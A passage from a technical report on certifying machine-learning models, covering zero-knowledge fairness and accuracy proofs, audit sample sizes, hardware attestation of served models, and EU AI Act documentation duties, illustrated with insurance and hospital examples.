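Suppose Ana claims for a damaged car. The model *f* looks at her gender and at details such as the repair cost and the age of the car. Let *d* be the distance between two claims, measured on those details but ignoring gender. The model is fair to Ana's claim *x*\* up to a radius *r* if

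*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*) for every claim *x* with *d*(*x*, *x*\*) ≤ *r*

The certificate states the number *r*. The software rescales each detail by its standard deviation, so *r* = 0.5 means that any claim within half a standard deviation of Ana's gets the same decision, whether a man or a woman makes it.

FairProof works for networks built with ReLU, which divide the space of possible claims into flat-sided regions. The software starts in the region that contains Ana's claim and searches outwards, nearest side first, until it reaches a side where the decision changes. It does this once for each gender and reports the shorter distance. To save computation, it measures the distance to the whole plane containing each side. The plane may come closer to Ana's claim than the side does, so the reported *r* can be too small but not too large.

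The insurer then proves that these regions follow from the committed weights, that the search visited them in the right order, and that it stopped where the decision changes. It also proves that the decision Ana received came from the committed model.

On German Credit, a standard set of loan applications, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and seconds to check, and its size was 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks were small, with two hidden layers of at most eight neurons each. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Yadav and colleagues say the method may not be feasible for very large models.

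The published algorithm also appears to miss an obvious case. It searches for a change of decision among men's claims and among women's claims, but its description includes no comparison between the two groups. A model that approved every man and denied every woman would have no decision boundary within either group, so both searches would yield unlimited fairness, even though such a model violates the definition. The insurer could fix this with little extra work by also proving that Ana would get the same decision as a man.

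Even a correct certificate would not show that Ana's decision was right. A model that denies every claim is perfectly fair by this definition.

### OATH and group fairness during use

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) presents OATH, which certifies group fairness. The usual measure is demographic parity, the gap between the approval rates of two groups. If the insurer approves 70% of men's claims and 64% of women's, the gap is six percentage points. The model passes if the gap is no larger than a public limit *θ*.

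An earlier version, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), describes three phases. In the first, the insurer commits to its model and a set of past claims, and proves that the gap on those claims is within the limit. This is weak evidence because the insurer chooses the claims.

The second phase takes place while customers use the service. Ana signs her claim, the insurer signs its decision, and Ana's software sends the auditor a commitment to both. If a later check fails, the signatures show who altered the record.

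In the third phase, the audit, the insurer proves that the approval rates over all recorded claims are within the limit. It could still have cheated by answering customers with a different model or by changing the records afterwards. The auditor therefore picks *ν* claims at random from each group. For each one, the insurer proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's commitment.

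To change the measured gap by *ε*, a dishonest insurer has to tamper with a share of the men's claims and a share of the women's claims that add up to at least *ε*. In one of the groups, the share is therefore at least *ε*/2, and the chance that the auditor's sample misses every altered claim is at most

(1 − *ε*/2)^*ν*

With 3,800 checks per group, an insurer that shifts the gap by one percentage point has about a 1 in 190 million chance of escaping detection. The preprint gives the same probability for 1,000 checks per group, but the formula gives 0.67%.

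For a simple statistical model, each authenticated answer took about 0.23 seconds and the audit about 83 minutes on a laptop. For a network of 130 weights, customers waited 0.23 seconds, compared with 236 seconds with FairProof. For an image network with 42.5 million weights, the researchers estimated that a million queries would take about 115 days of computing, compared with 17 years if every answer were proved separately.

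*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on a model's unfairness from properties of its weights, without running the model on individual cases. The system proved one such limit for a model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. The limit can be higher than the model's actual unfairness, so a fair model might fail.

OATH assumes that the insurer, the auditor and the customers do not collude, that customers describe their claims truthfully, and that nobody invents customers. Without the last assumption, an insurer could create a thousand fictitious women and approve all their claims, so someone outside the system has to confirm that the customers are real.

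OATH and FairProof can also give conflicting results for the same model. To even out approval rates, OATH's first phase lets the insurer set a separate threshold for each group. If men need a score of 0.60 and women 0.55, a claim that scores 0.57 succeeds for a woman and fails for a man, which violates individual fairness. An insurer can also satisfy demographic parity by approving the best claims from one group and the worst from another. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026), a student project at MIT, raises this problem and adds individual fairness to OATH's audit. Its check compares every pair of claims, or about 500 billion pairs for a million claims.

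### What a test on 738 claims establishes

OATH's audit covers decisions the insurer has already made. A regulator that has to approve a model before anyone uses it needs to predict how the model will perform. Suppose the regulator has a set of claims for which experts have settled the right decision, and the insurer proves that the committed model gets 8% of them wrong. The regulator still needs to know how often the model will be wrong on new claims.

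If the *n* test claims are an independent random sample of the claims the model will face, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. The chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than *ε* is at most 2exp(−2*nε*²). Setting this equal to *δ* and solving for *n* gives the formula ZkAudit uses to choose its sample sizes:

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

For a margin of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, *ε* and *δ* are both 0.05. Dividing ln(40), or 3.689, by 0.005 gives 737.8, so the regulator needs 738 claims. If the model gets 59 of them wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 13%.

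| Margin | Claims needed for 95% confidence | Claims needed for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 738 | 1,521 |
| 2 percentage points | 4,612 | 9,502 |
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 | 38,005 |

The regulator needs the same number of claims whether the model has a hundred weights or a hundred billion, and however many customers the insurer has. Checking fairness takes more data because the regulator has to estimate two approval rates. With 738 claims from each group, the two estimates could be off by five points in opposite directions, which would make the estimated gap between the groups off by ten.

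### When the provider knew the test claims

The calculation treats the model as fixed and the claims as random. If a model is wrong on 30% of all claims, the chance that it gets at most 10% wrong in a fresh sample of 738 is less than 1 in 10²⁵. This figure doesn't apply if the insurer knew the 738 claims before it fixed the model, because the model may have memorized the answers. It could then get all 738 right and still be wrong on 30% of other claims. The zero-knowledge proof would still be valid, since the committed model does give the right answers on the test.

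The bound can fail even if the insurer is honest. An insurer might train a thousand versions of its model, try them all on a known test set and submit the best. Each version has its own chance of a lucky score, so the regulator has to divide *δ* by a thousand and needs 2,120 claims instead of 738. This correction is impossible if the insurer has adjusted the model to the test claims in ways nobody can count.

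In July 2026, Luck and colleagues reported that a provider could get a certificate of above 99% accuracy for a model that scored below 30% on fresh data, and that six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. FairProof and OATH are not among the six, because both check the model on customers' own cases. (Luck and Franzese also helped design OATH.) But FairProof and OATH certificates also apply only to the cases checked.

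### A definition that covers new claims

Luck and colleagues object to what the earlier schemes are designed to guarantee, not to their cryptography. For example, Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues published a system in 2020 for proving the accuracy of decision trees. Under its definition of soundness, a provider cannot prove a false accuracy figure for a given dataset, but the definition does not specify where the dataset comes from or when the provider first sees it.

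The new definition concerns the underlying distribution, here the whole population of claims from which the test claims come. A provider whose model performs badly on that population must fail the audit, except with a small probability, no matter how it trained the model.

No finite test can measure the true error rate exactly, so the definition allows a margin around the limit. Suppose the regulator wants an error rate of at most 10% and tests the model on 10,000 claims, which gives a margin of two percentage points. The regulator sets the pass mark at 12% errors on the test. A model whose true rate is 10% or less will pass, and one whose true rate is above 14% will fail, each with a probability of more than 99.9%. Models in between may pass or fail. A certificate should therefore state "at most 14%" rather than the 10% target or the 12% pass mark. With only 738 claims, it could state no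 more than "at most 20%", with 95% confidence.

In the procedure that meets this definition, the insurer first commits to its model. The auditor then draws fresh claims, independently of the model and its training data, and sends them to the insurer, which proves that the committed model meets the pass mark on those claims. This order, which zkLLMPoT also uses for language models, prevents the provider from fitting its model to the test, so the sample-size calculation holds again.

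Luck and colleagues prove that the procedure works with any commitment scheme and any zero-knowledge proof with the standard security properties. The 2020 system for decision trees could carry out the third step without modification. Most of the existing engineering therefore remains useful, and the main change is when the insurer learns the test data.

Testing the model on fresh claims does not work for every property. It does not help with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, because the provider chooses those data. One suggestion is for each person to sign their own record, so that a provider could not make up or duplicate people, but Luck and colleagues leave the details to future work.

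### The cost of fresh data

An audit normally reveals the test claims to the insurer, so the auditor cannot use them again for a later version of the model. If the insurer retrains its model every month, it needs a new commitment and a new set of claims every month. It also needs both if it fails an audit and wants to try again.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate model will pass. If such a model has a 5% chance of passing a single audit, an insurer that submits inadequate models twenty times has a 64% chance of passing at least once, even if each audit uses fresh claims. With the stricter test on 10,000 claims, that chance is at most about 1.3%. The auditor should limit the number of attempts, or at least record the failed ones in the certificate.

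The test data may cost more than the proofs, because somebody has to decide the correct outcome of each claim. If one experienced assessor needs half an hour per claim, 738 claims take about nine working weeks, and 10,000 claims would take two and a half years. A very narrow margin requires more claims, which raises the cost of both the test data and the proof.

Luck and colleagues describe two ways to avoid collecting a new set each time. The auditor and the insurer could compute the result jointly without the auditor revealing the claims, but this needs heavier cryptography. Or the auditor could check the model continuously on customers' own cases, as OATH does. Luck and colleagues leave a detailed comparison to later work.

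### Who supplies the fresh data

The obvious source of new claims is the insurer, which receives them every day. If it has already committed to its model, it can no longer fit the model to these claims, but it could still give the auditor only the easy ones. The auditor should therefore choose claims at random from a complete list, and needs some way to know that the list is complete. In OATH, customers send their commitments directly to the auditor, which makes it harder for the insurer to leave anyone out.

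The auditor could instead use claims from other insurers. These would be independent of the model but might come from a different population. An insurer that mainly covers young drivers in cities will learn little from a test on retired drivers in the countryside. The audit would also reveal private information about one company's customers to another. And the auditor would have to be honest, because it could choose data that gave the result it wanted. This is partly why the OATH preprint lets the insurer supply the first set of data.

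The claims must also be independent of each other. If 400 of the 738 come from a single hailstorm, the model may get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong for the same reason. The sample then contains much less information than 738 independent claims would, and the bound does not apply.

A hospital that buys X-ray software is better placed to test it than the regulator, because its radiologists interpret new X-rays every day from the patients on whom the hospital will use the model. It could ask the developer to commit to the model and then test it on X-rays from the following weeks. The result would be more relevant to the hospital's own patients than any general certificate, though not necessarily to another hospital's patients.

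### When the population changes

An accuracy certificate can become wrong even if the model stays the same. Suppose the insurer's model makes errors on 5% of ordinary claims and 40% of flood claims. If floods account for 2% of claims at the audit, the overall error rate is 5.7%. If they account for 20% after a few wet years, the rate rises to 12%, even though the commitment still matches the weights and the signature is still valid.

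A careful issuer would therefore state in the certificate which population and dates the test claims came from, and set an early expiry date. This helps with gradual change but not with a sudden flood. Franzese and colleagues cite such changes as one reason for certifying fairness on live queries instead of a fixed dataset. *Algorithmic fairness* (Cano Cordoba, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) also treats fairness as something to monitor while a system runs. It models the system's decisions as a series of coin tosses whose odds can change over time.

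Demographic parity is relatively easy to monitor, because the auditor needs only the decisions and the customers' groups. Accuracy is harder, because someone first has to determine the right decision for each claim. If assessors review 200 randomly chosen claims a month, they need almost four months to review 738, and by then the earliest claims may no longer represent current ones. With a smaller sample, the auditor would notice a drop in accuracy sooner, but the margin of error would be wider. Either way, the auditor discovers the drop only after the insurer has wrongly decided some claims.

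### Certification by directional sharpness

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate that needs no test data. It relies on a pattern that researchers have observed in many neural networks. A model tends to do almost as well on new data as on its training data if small changes to its weights barely increase its training error, and is more likely to do worse if they increase that error sharply.

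To measure this, the software takes a handful of training examples, often 8 or 16, and computes

*s* = *ρ*‖∇*L*(*w*)‖

Here *L* is the model's error on those examples, and *s* estimates how much that error could rise if the weights moved a small distance *ρ*. The software then adjusts the weights slightly, picks new examples and repeats the measurement, usually for a total of five or ten measurements. Directional sharpness is how much the results fluctuate, adjusted for the size of the error. The provider proves in zero knowledge that this number is below a public threshold.

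Across 1,152 image models, directional sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the gap between test and training error, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. An established measure of sharpness reached 0.60. The researchers also built five pairs of models with nearly the same observed accuracy. One model in each pair had a hidden fault, such as mislabelled training data. Directional sharpness separated the models in every pair, much more clearly than the older measure did. These results are promising, but most of the experiments used networks that classify small images, and an insurer's model may behave differently.

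The proof should take much less time than a full proof of training. For VGG-11, the network that Kaizen used, Tan and colleagues estimate 89 minutes, compared with 118,671 hours to prove 150 passes through the data. Both estimates are extrapolations from Kaizen's published figures.

Their method assumes that someone has authenticated the training data, so that the provider cannot invent, replace or alter them. Tan and colleagues explicitly exclude providers that can choose the dataset freely. For the X-ray model, the collector could authenticate the images by signing the commitments to them, as it could for ZkAudit. The insurer trains on its own claims records, so there may be no outside party to vouch for them. The commit-first procedure does not assume authenticated training data, because it tests the finished model on data from elsewhere.

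Tan and colleagues state that the proof establishes the value of directional sharpness, not its link to performance on new data. That link is a statistical pattern involving the difference between training and test error, so a model that is equally poor on both could get a good score. In the certification setting they describe, the verifier has the model and only the training data stay secret, which would not suit an insurer that wants to hide its weights. Directional sharpness could be a useful warning sign when fresh test data are scarce, but a regulator could not convert it into an error rate for next year's claims.

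## Hardware attestation and the link to the model in use

Suppose the contractor stops delivering the report-summarising model to the hospital and offers it as an online service instead. The contractor's signature still covers the model files with digest *e*₃, and a zero-knowledge proof could show how well those weights perform on a test. But the hospital now receives only summaries, so it has no files to hash and can't tell whether a particular summary came from the model with digest *e*₃ or from a smaller, cheaper one.

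Providers can save money by swapping models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to cut costs that customers would struggle to notice, such as sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights with fewer bits, ignoring part of a long document, or reusing an earlier answer to a similar question.

*AEX* (2026) proposes a format in which the service signs the request and the answer together, which lets the hospital detect tampering by a middleman. The signature does not prove which weights produced the answer, since a dishonest contractor can sign a substitute model's summary just as easily.

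### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether customers can tell by themselves which model they are using. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized version. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance, although the same method had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. MMLU scores were hardly more useful, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% and its quantized version 77.8%.

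A statistical comparison of outputs worked better for large models, but it also did no better than chance when the provider used the quantized version for only a fifth of requests. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

The best signal came from log probabilities, which record how likely each token was under the model. The customer can use them only if it has its own copy of the weights for comparison and the provider releases the log probabilities. Even then, the same weights give slightly different values on different chips and software.

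Honest providers also differ in how they run a model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that they choose settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and usually don't document them. An audit that compares the service with a single reference set-up can mistake these choices for a substitution. In tests reported in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged 78% of complete substitutions and only 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which only the model's reasoning effort had changed, so a flag was only about 1.3 times as likely after a substitution as after a change in effort. A customer who paid for high effort might object to that change too, even though the model was the same.

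### How a processor attests to its software

Hardware attestation addresses the problem from the provider's side. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer where the processor encrypts a running program's memory and keeps out all other software, including the operating system. The processor can also sign a statement about which program it has loaded. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which the contractor could use as follows.

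The processor hashes the serving program as it loads, producing a digest called the measurement. The measurement covers only the software present at the start, so the program itself has to read in the weights and hash them, which gives *e*₃. The program also generates a new key pair. The hospital then sends a random number, and the processor signs a report that covers the measurement, *e*₃, the new public key and the random number. It signs with a key that is tied to the chip and that the chip's maker has certified.

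The hospital's software traces the certificate back to the maker, checks that the maker has not revoked it, and verifies the signature. The random number shows that the attestation report is new. The software then compares the measurement with the value it expects for the approved program. If they match, the hospital encrypts its radiology report with the new public key. Only the program in the TEE has the private key, so the contractor can't quietly send the radiology report to another machine.

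The hospital's assurance now depends on what the approved program does. If its source code is public and always compiles to the same file, the hospital can compile it and compute the expected measurement itself. If the contractor keeps the program secret, Imamura notes, the hospital can confirm only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE." A secret program could hash the weights whose digest is *e*₃, report that digest, and then answer with another model. The weights can therefore stay secret, but someone the hospital trusts must be able to inspect the program that loads them.

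Imamura proposes a way to keep the program secret too. The contractor would run two public tools in TEEs. One compiles the secret source code and attests which program it produced, and the other examines the same code and attests the results. The prototype ran Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security problems. Imamura warns that a developer could run many audits and show customers only the favourable ones, so customers should specify in advance which checks they require.

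### Laminator

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses TEEs to turn model card entries into attested statements. For each kind of entry, a short Python script measures the relevant property inside Intel's SGX, an early type of TEE. The script outputs a fragment of a model card with the digests of the files it used, and the processor signs a report covering the output. The verifier's software has a list of approved scripts and the claims each may be used to support, so a script approved for measuring accuracy can't be used to support a claim about training data.

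The researchers trained six models with between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews.

| Attested statement | What it ties together | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up of the data | Dataset and, for example, its share of women | 0.36–2.05% |
| Training | Dataset, settings, model design and final weights | At most 0.32% |
| Accuracy | Weights, test set and score | At most 0.35% |
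| Single answer | Weights, input and output | 40–3,955% |

The training statement could replace the developer's word that the dataset with digest *d* produced the weights with digest *e*, because an inspected script carries out the training and reports both digests. If *d* matches the digest in the collector's credential, the hospital can trace the finished weights back to the collector's consent claim. The hospital must still take the collector's word for the consent itself, and Duddu and colleagues likewise rely on outside certifiers for facts that no computation can establish.

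For the largest model, attestation added 1.39 seconds to almost 11 hours of training. The percentages are relative to runs that already used a TEE, so they exclude the overhead of moving the work there. A developer who has already trained a model on ordinary machines would have to train it again to obtain a training statement.

### Attesting the make-up of training data

Suppose a regulator requires about half of the patients in the X-ray collection to be women. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt by the same research group to check such requirements without special hardware. The method relies on the traces that training data leave in a model's weights. The verifier trains about a thousand small models on data with different shares of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the share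 from the first layer of weights.

The method was often unreliable. The researchers set the classifier to wrongly accept 5% of the models that failed the requirement. For models trained on X-rays of hands, it accepted only 53% of those whose training data were about half women, even with a tolerance of ten percentage points either way. For models trained on census records, it accepted 13%. It did much better at the extremes, such as when the data included no women.

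A rejected developer could appeal to a cryptographic check, in which two independent servers count the records and repeat the training without either seeing the data. The check gave the right answer, but even for very small networks it took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of communication. In Laminator, the script reads the data and counts the records directly. Attesting a proportion added 36 milliseconds for the census records and about a second for the face images.

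The attested proportion is still wrong if a clinic entered the wrong sex for some patients. Without the training statement, the regulator also can't know whether the developer used that dataset for the model on sale.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other and won't reveal the model or the test. Each checks an attestation from the same TEE, then sends its files encrypted so that only the program inside can read them. The program runs the test, publishes a single score with an attestation that covers the digests of the model, the test code and the test data, and then shuts down. When the provider later offers the model to the public from a TEE, the program there won't start unless the weights match the digest in the audit.

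Unlike the commit-first procedure of Luck and colleagues, this one never shows the insurer the test claims, so the auditor could reuse them for next month's model. Each published score still reveals a little about the claims, so an insurer that could submit hundreds of versions of its model might gradually fit it to the test.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The researchers gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic replies. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the unquantized model on an ordinary graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. The paper gives a factor of 21.7, but that figure matches its price for an ordinary processor without a TEE.

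Most of the slowdown came from running the model without a graphics processor. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor that can extend a TEE's protection to its own memory. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, a loss of 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was 15%. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that a protected model still had to fit on a single graphics processor.

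Schnabl and colleagues let a provider audit a quantized version of a model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the quantized version was made from the full model. The attestation establishes how the provider made the quantized version, but not that the two behave alike. On the exam questions, the quantized version in the TEE scored 51.4% and the full model scored 58.9%, so a customer who uses the full model should want an audit of that model.

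An attestation also shows only that a particular test program ran and produced a particular score. It would be just as valid for a test with ten easy questions, or for one whose answers the provider already knew. In the toxicity test, a second model classified the replies as toxic or not, so the attested rate of 2.4% includes that model's errors.

### Certificates for single answers

Even with an attested server, if a summary omits a lung nodule and the patient sues years later, the hospital needs evidence that this model produced this summary from this report. In the design of Schnabl and colleagues, each answer comes with an attestation that covers the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. The hospital can keep the attestation, and can also show it to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

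Signing every answer with the chip's own key is slow. In Laminator's tests this took 23 to 32 milliseconds, many times longer than the smallest model needed to answer. A cheaper method is for the program to generate an ordinary signing key when it starts, have the processor attest that key once, and then sign each answer with it. This cut the signing time to at most 5 milliseconds. The total extra time was still between 17% and 117% of the time for an unattested answer. (The paper's table labels these ratios as percentages, which makes them look a hundred times smaller.)

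Rehashing the whole model for every answer took most of the remaining time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes hashing the weights once at startup and using an attested signing key. Its certificates also cover the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider gives the model before the user's text. This matters because different instructions can change a summary without changing *e*₃.

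Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose similar certificates for models that run on an organisation's own computers. Each certificate records the time, the device, the model's digest, the number of bits per weight, the version of the software, and digests of the question and the answer. The computer's security chip signs this record. To check it, an auditor

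1. follows the chip's certificate back to its maker,
2. verifies the signature,
3. compares the measurements of the computer's software with approved values,
4. compares the model's digest with the one its publisher lists, and
5. hashes the answer and compares the result with the record.

The third step matters most because the chip signs whatever record the software gives it, without observing the model at work. The certificate is therefore reliable only if the software is. The list also omits the question put to the model. An auditor should hash the question too, because otherwise a hospital could present a genuine summary of one patient's report as the summary of another's.

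### The Weight Custody Manifest

Attestation can also protect a model's owner from its customers. If the hospital insisted on keeping patient data on its own machines, the contractor would have to deliver the weights and might worry about copies. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for this situation. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes an OPAQUE executive as saying that the format "protects the model from the customer."

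The contractor delivers the encrypted weights with a signed manifest that identifies them and lists the measurements of approved serving programs. When the hospital starts such a program in a TEE, the program requests the decryption key from a key service. The service sends a single-use challenge, checks the attestation and compares the measurement with the list. If both checks pass, it encrypts the key so that only the attested program can read it. The program must renew its permission regularly, and stop and erase the key if the permission lapses. The manifest can also refer to an OpenSSF signature on the model files, so the hospital can check who published them.

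*Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by the same executive, describes the public demonstration. The key service released a key to a program with an approved measurement and refused a program with a changed measurement. However, the demonstration used invented attestations and a placeholder key, with no protected chip or model weights. The 91 public test cases also use invented certificates and skip the cryptographic checks for graphics processors. The tests show that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that it keeps model weights safe.

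OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an H100 and on protected AMD and Intel servers. These runs are more relevant evidence, but outsiders can't repeat them using the public demonstration. The format also doesn't ensure that an approved program is safe. If the serving program has a function that exports the weights, a correct attestation will still release the key to it.

### Hardware compared with zero-knowledge proofs

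For running a large model every day, protected hardware is far ahead on speed.

| | Protected hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | 3% less output on a busy server, 8 billion weights (Cai and colleagues) | 450 seconds to prove one answer, 0.6 billion weights (Song) |
| Training | About 0.3 seconds per image, 14.7 million weights (Duddu and colleagues) | 47.5–328.3 seconds per image, 3.5 million weights (ZkAudit) |
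| Equipment | Particular processors | Any sufficiently powerful computer |
| What the verifier trusts | The maker's keys, the firmware, the machine's physical security and the measured program | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |

The two training figures aren't strictly comparable, because Laminator's face images were only 48 pixels square. They also don't show that hardware can handle larger models in training. VeriLoRA has proved fine-tuning steps, each taking minutes, for models with 13 billion weights, while Laminator's largest model had about a thousandth as many. This difference in size probably reflects the researchers' choice of experiments more than a limit of the hardware.

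Song shortens proving time by checking a random sample of the computation. An ordinary computer can check the resulting proof in about 10 milliseconds, but the sampling weakens the guarantee. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the words, in every answer and still pass. Song argues that common ways of cheating, such as using a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation and would be caught. Lowering the limit on undetected cheating from 50% to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Song also says the argument that this faster version protects the model's secrets is unfinished.

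A lighter method may be enough for some customers. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) bind a model's computation to a commitment and report that this adds 0.97% to the provider's time for LLaMA 2. They test the scheme against particular attacks, which is weaker evidence than a proof covering every possible attack.

The case for proofs is that protected hardware requires its users to trust a lot. Anyone who controlled the maker's signing keys could certify a processor that doesn't exist. A flaw in the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, could let other programs into the TEE, although a verifier can refuse chips that lack the latest fix. The hospital also has to trust every component of the measured program, including libraries that nobody there has read.

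Physical security is the hardest of these to arrange. Researchers with physical access to the machine have broken such protections, and Intel and AMD have responded that their products are not designed to resist attacks of this kind. Schnabl and colleagues are more optimistic and rely on encrypted memory to keep physical attackers out. Pogorelec notes that an attacker who takes a key from the chip can produce valid signatures that look the same as the chip's own.

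This weakness matters more for audits than for the usual use of a TEE. A company that rents a protected server normally wants to hide its data from the cloud operator, which has a reputation to lose and little interest in any one customer. Here the hospital wants to check the contractor, and if the contractor owns the server, it has all the time it needs to open the case. The hospital could reduce the risk by requiring the contractor to use a large cloud company's data centre, where the contractor can't touch the machines.

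Another precaution is to run the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to break every machine. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this weakens secrecy, because breaking any one machine would expose the model and the test.

The hospital could also combine the two methods. The contractor would attest every summary and also supply a zero-knowledge proof for a few that the hospital picked at random afterwards. For a model as small as the one in Song's test, ten proofs a day would take 75 minutes of computing. A contractor with a stolen chip key could still forge attestations, but it would risk being asked for a proof it could not produce.

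## The EU AI Act and the use of credentials for accountability

If the contractor refuses to attest its server or prove any of its answers, the hospital can only take its business elsewhere. Public authorities have more power. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, obliges companies to produce certain kinds of evidence and lets authorities demand to see it. Companies could use verifiable credentials and zero-knowledge proofs to meet some of their duties under the Act, though it requires neither.

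The Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and another for high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that EU law already regulates. The X-ray software probably falls under Annex I, since diagnostic software usually counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as credit scoring and hiring. The insurer's model for car claims is probably not high-risk, because Annex III's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies.

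### Which duties apply now

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the law's official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
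| General-purpose models: technical documentation, copyright policy, public training summary | 2 August 2025 |
| Annex III uses: technical documentation, logs and other requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products: the same requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Conformity assessment, certificates and registration | 2 August 2026, but with little effect yet |

The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Certificates, in the last row, are covered by the fifth section, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44* still gives the original date for them. But assessors have almost nothing to certify until the postponed sections apply, because those sections define which systems are high-risk and what requirements they must meet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay also gives Europe's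 standards bodies time to publish standards on how to comply.

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If the developer sells one copy of the X-ray software before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. A dated, signed list of file digests would be good evidence that the developer is still selling the version it sold before the deadline.

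The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an online interface or its source code, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus put the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can enter the company's premises, copy its records and order it to keep documents.

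### The public summary of training content

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. Providers of open-source models don't have to supply technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risks, but they must still publish the summary, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. So IBM would have to publish one for Granite. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* dates the official template to 24 July 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summary as a way to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights.

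IBM could sign the summary together with a digest of the model's weights. A photographer who saved a copy could then show which model the summary was about and whether IBM had since edited the summary. A zero-knowledge proof could also prove a narrow fact about the data, such as that no committed training text shares a long passage with any book on a public list.

Neither would establish that the summary is complete or detailed enough. Somebody has to judge how much detail a photographer needs. Comparing the summary with the training records requires access to those records, which the Commission can demand but the photographer can't.

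Under Article 53, a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard can show "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could offer credentials or proofs for this purpose, but the Commission would have to assess whether they were adequate.

### Technical documentation and logs

The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation for authorities and assessors. Most of it is prose about how the system works, what could go wrong and how the provider tested it. The developer of the X-ray software could sign a digest of each version of this documentation and enter it in a public log, as Sigstore does for model files. If the software later harmed a patient, the developer could not rewrite the page on known weaknesses without detection. A zero-knowledge proof could support an accuracy figure, but it would add little else, because authorities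 can read the documents in confidence and a person has to judge whether the developer took the risks seriously.

Credentials would be more useful between companies. A firm that turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then disclose known limitations and failures and give the firm technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. It can be fined if it doesn't. A signed list of the limitations it disclosed would help settle a later dispute about what each company knew.

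High-risk systems must also log events automatically. The rule, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires the logs to help people notice new risks and substantial changes and monitor the system in use. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the firm's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

To make the log tamper-evident, the developer could include the digest of each entry in the next one and send the newest digest to the hospital every night. Deleting or editing an earlier entry would break the chain. The developer could also commit to the log and prove, for example, that the software flagged similar shares of men's and women's X-rays, without revealing any patient's record. But the chain and the proof would cover only the events the software recorded. They would omit cases in which a radiologist overruled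 the software, for example, if the software didn't log them.

### Conformity assessment, certificates and registration

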